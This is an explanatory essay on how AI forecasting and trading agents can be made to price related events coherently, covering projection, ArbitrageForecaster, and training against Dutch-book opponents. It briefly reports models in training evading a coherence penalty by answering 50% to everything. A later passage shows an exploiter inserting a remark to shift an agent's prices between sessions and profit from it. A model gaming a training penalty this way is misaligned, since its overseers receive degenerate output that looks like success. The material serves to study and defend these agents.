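When an agent has to price many kinds of event, software can replace the model's prices with the nearest coherent ones, which is called projection. For an event and its opposite, projection subtracts half of the excess over 1 from each price, so 0.60 and 0.50 become 0.55 and 0.45.

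Projection also makes prices slightly more accurate. If the bank cuts rates, the total squared error falls from 0.410 with the original prices to 0.405 with the new ones. If it doesn't, the total falls from 0.610 to 0.605. Projection reduces the total squared error in every possible outcome, for any group of events, as long as the events are related in the way the software assumes.

That guarantee applies to the group of prices as a whole, not to each price. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 0.40 and by at least 5% at 0.50. Projection changes both to 0.45. If the true chances are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was correct and projection makes it wrong, but the total squared error falls from 0.040 to 0.025.

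Kotawala applies projection to agents that divide a question among several models. The software first makes each model's prices coherent on their own. It then adjusts the combined prices to satisfy the relations between models, and repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. This removed the conflicts in all 1,876 test assignments, apart from rounding error, in about a millisecond per group and without querying the models again. It also improved the Brier score for three of the four kinds of relation. The score got slightly worse on questions about whether at least one of two events would happen, though this may be chance. Kotawala attributes the decline to some recorded outcomes that broke the logical relation built into the software.

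Kotawala compared projection with three remedies that rely on language models. The table shows the average distance from the nearest coherent prices for groups of events in which exactly one would happen.

| Remedy | Groups | Average distance | Groups still above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.214 | 86% |
| Give each model web search results | 30 | 0.283 | 87% |
| Tell each model about the whole group | 30 | 0.066 | 53% |
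| Have another model combine the prices | 100 | 0.028 | 15% |
| Projection | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Web search didn't help because it told each model more about its own event but nothing about the prices the other models were giving. On the same 30 groups, the average distance without search was 0.260, and search didn't improve 20 of them. Describing the whole group to each model addressed this more directly, but the models still chose their prices separately. The combining model was given all the prices and did much better, though it made seven groups worse. Most of the harm from the two prompting remedies was to prices that were already nearly coherent.

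The comparison favours projection, as Kotawala acknowledges, because the software received the exact relations between the events while the models had to work them out from the text. Language models can remove such conflicts under better conditions. In another of Kotawala's tests, a reasoning model that could question the other models and submit a final set of prices left no conflicts in 200 attempts, but it needed nearly seven calls per question, compared with one for projection. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a group of forecasts and a list of the relations between them, it removed every violation, but its Brier score got 4% worse.

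An operator who doesn't want to change every price can have the software raise an alarm only when the distance is large. A threshold of 0.15 flagged a quarter of the bets in Kotawala's data and caught 91% of those where the conflict did most harm. But Kotawala chose it with ordinary betting in mind. For an event and its opposite, a distance of 0.15 means the prices add up to about 1.21, so an exploiter could make up to 0.10 per contract without triggering the alarm. The rate-cut prices, at a distance of 0.07, wouldn't trigger it either. Since projection takes almost no computation, an operator who expects exploiters should apply it every time.

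### Repairs that ask more questions

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which corrects incoherent probabilities before it answers. Given a question, it writes a related one, such as its opposite, and gets probabilities for both from the underlying model. It then calculates the coherent prices that an exploiter would move those probabilities to, and returns the price for the original question. If the model gave 0.60 for a question and 0.50 for its opposite, ArbitrageForecaster would answer about 0.55.

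This doesn't guarantee consistency even on the relation it repairs. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.50 to a question, 0.60 to a rewording of it, and 0.70 to a rewording of the rewording. The forecaster answers the original question by averaging the first two, which gives about 0.55, and answers the first rewording by averaging the second and third, which gives about 0.65. The two answers still conflict because each averages a different pair. Applying the procedure to its own output narrows the gap.

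The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o-mini. On the news questions, one round of repairs for opposites lowered the failure rate on that check from 43% to 33%, and four rounds lowered it to 9%. But over the same four rounds, the failure rate for "both events happen" rose from 20% to 65%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Repairing reworded questions had better side effects, with the Brier score improving to 0.175. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy or results on the checks it doesn't target.

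It is also expensive. Running all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and each further round multiplies that number by 49. The researchers estimate that with GPT-4o-mini, the cost per question would be about $0.02 for one round and about $2,500 for four.

Yuan and colleagues get better results by using the reasons behind each forecast. Projection treats two conflicting forecasts as equally trustworthy, but one may rest on recent polls and the other on a guess. Claude Opus 4.7 writes related questions for each original question, making groups that average about seven questions. GPT-5.1 searches the web and forecasts each question separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads all the forecasts and reasoning in a group and revises the forecasts. Yuan and colleagues trained this model on questions with known outcomes, rewarding it for accuracy, consistency and staying close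 to the original forecasts.

On 1,587 later questions, the revised forecasts had a 9.3% better Brier score, and the three measures of inconsistency fell by 83% to 90%. Projection removed all the inconsistency but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the smaller model, its gain in accuracy shrank to 2.7%, while most of the gain in consistency remained. So the improvement in accuracy comes mainly from the reasoning, but a model can make forecasts more consistent with little more than the numbers. FutureSearch's reviewer, which also revised related forecasts together, produced a similar but smaller gain in accuracy.

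The remaining incoherence matters more to a trading agent than the percentage removed. The root-mean-square gap between 1 and the sum of the probabilities assigned to an event and its opposite fell from 0.22 to 0.07. A gap of 0.07 still allows a guaranteed profit of about 0.035 per contract, twice Kalshi's highest fee for accepting an offer. An operator could remove the rest by projecting the revised forecasts onto coherent probabilities.

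### Training models to be coherent

Training a model to give coherent prices would avoid the need for repairs. Andrews proposes using the largest guaranteed profit, *L*, as a penalty during training. The penalty is zero when the prices are coherent and grows steadily as they move away from coherence. Developers could generate unlimited practice questions with known logical relations, and they wouldn't have to wait for outcomes or pay people to label answers.

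Andrews makes a similar proposal for preferences. The model divides a budget between goods at various prices, and software looks for contradictions, such as choosing each of two baskets when the other was cheaper. The penalty depends on how far the budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. Andrews considers another measure, the amount of money someone could extract with a money pump, unappealing for this purpose because it can jump when a choice changes slightly, though it seems more relevant here. Andrews made these proposals without training any models.

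Dragonevskiy trained models against an opponent that searches for the most profitable Dutch book against a model's answers, and penalised each model by the amount of the profit. In the first experiment, on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the typical guaranteed profit from a claim and its negation fell from 0.237 per contract to 0.003. But two of the four runs achieved this in a useless way. A model can avoid the penalty by answering 50% to everything, or by giving extreme answers that are consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth.

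Adding a reward for accurate probabilities on known facts mostly solved this. Eight of ten runs stayed healthy, the typical profit from negations was 0.0015, and the models answered 85% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83% for models trained without the opponent. The average profit from asking the same question in two formats fell less, to 0.041, compared with 0.116 without the opponent, and is still enough to cover Kalshi's fee. In an experiment without the opponent, the accuracy reward reduced the conflict over negations but not the conflict between formats.

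The method worked on a second family of models but was less stable at a larger size. With 7 billion parameters, one of four runs lost factual accuracy. Four runs with different settings avoided this problem, but that is too few to show that the new settings reliably prevent it. The effect of the training also depended partly on wording. When Dragonevskiy replaced "it is not the case that" with "it is false that", the profit rose from almost nothing to 0.005, still far below the 0.126 for models trained without the opponent.

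One of these experiments also produced a result that exploiters could use. Dragonevskiy replaced the perfect opponent with a small network that had to learn which bets were worth making. The network chose among four real Dutch books and four decoys whose claimed logical relation was false, and it received only the prices and surface features such as negation words. By the end of training, it put 75% of its budget on the real Dutch books.

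Training for accuracy may reduce incoherence as a side effect. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts. Its violations fell on the tests of Paleka and colleagues, although the training didn't target those tests. Yuan and colleagues also found that when they removed the reward for consistency, their model's violations still fell by 37% to 52%, with no loss of accuracy. When the reward was included, it accounted for much of the improvement.

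Little of this work concerns bets spread over time, which depend on how an agent's prices respond to news. Andrews mentions two relevant results. Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models' predictions drifted in ways that a coherent forecaster's wouldn't, and that training reduced the drift. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a program that updates correctly on evidence, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.

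### Too many relations to check

Each of these methods has to deal with the many ways prices can conflict. Suppose an agent gives each of three election candidates a 45% chance, and so pays 0.45 for a contract that pays 1 if that candidate wins. Any two of these prices are coherent, because at most one candidate can win and 0.90 is less than 1. But all three add up to 1.35, so an exploiter who sells the agent all three contracts keeps at least 0.35. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that passing all of its own pairwise tests doesn't establish that one probability distribution fits all the answers.

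Checking every combination of events for incoherent prices quickly becomes impractical, because 100 events form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, but about 17 trillion sets of ten. No known shortcut always works. For example, if an agent prices each of a long list of complicated statements at 1, its prices are coherent only if all the statements can be true together, and deciding whether they can is a famously hard problem in computer science. As Dragonevskiy puts it, a system with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some level.

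The exploiter faces the same difficulty but has an easier task, because it needs to find only one conflict that the operator missed. An operator can avoid the problem by generating one set of imagined futures and pricing every contract by the share of those futures in which it pays. Prices set this way are always coherent, however many contracts there are. However, the method handles rare events poorly. With 400 futures, an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance will appear in none of them about two times in three, and the agent would then give away contracts on that event unless it also charged a spread.

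### Relations that the software doesn't know about

Projection enforces only the relations it is given. Kotawala's method needs a complete list of them, which is available when a planning program generates questions in a fixed format but not when the relations have to be found in free text. Yuan and colleagues handle three kinds of relation: opposites, sets of events of which exactly one will happen, and chains in which each event implies the next. Their model generated questions to fit these relations, and they found no mistakes in the 150 groups they checked by hand. Finding relations among contracts written by other people is much harder, as Saguillo and colleagues discovered on Polymarket.

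Giving the software a false relation between contracts can be worse than leaving out a true one. In the earlier example of Elon Musk's job at Tesla, an agent might sensibly price his removal at 0.05 and his staying at 0.80, since he could also resign. Software that treated the two as opposites would raise the prices to 0.125 and 0.875. Anyone who had read the contract rules could then sell the agent both contracts for a total of 1.00, knowing that at most one could pay out.

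Projection also makes prices agree with each other only at one moment. Suppose an exploiter adds a remark that raises the model's price for no cut from 0.50 to 0.70 and leaves its price for a cut at 0.60. Projection then gives 0.45 for a cut, and the exploiter buys that contract. In a new session without the remark, projection gives 0.55, and the exploiter sells the contract back for a profit of 0.10, even though the prices in each session were coherent. To prevent this, the operator has to store the repaired prices and use them in every session until there is a good reason to change them.

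### Coherent prices that are wrong

Kotawala warns operators not to read too much into a small distance, because repaired prices can imply near-certainty and still be wrong. In the example of the largest stock-market listing by an AI start-up, the four prices added up to 2.50, including 0.39 for infrastructure. Projection takes 0.375 off each price, leaving infrastructure at 0.015. Dividing each price by the total is just as coherent but leaves infrastructure at 0.156, about ten times as much. The laws of probability don't favour either answer, and if the true chance is anywhere near 0.156, an agent that sells at 0.015 is charging far too little.

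The rate-cut agent has a milder version of the same problem. Projection lowers its price for a cut only from 0.60 to 0.55, so a trader who knows a cut is unlikely still keeps most of the expected profit.
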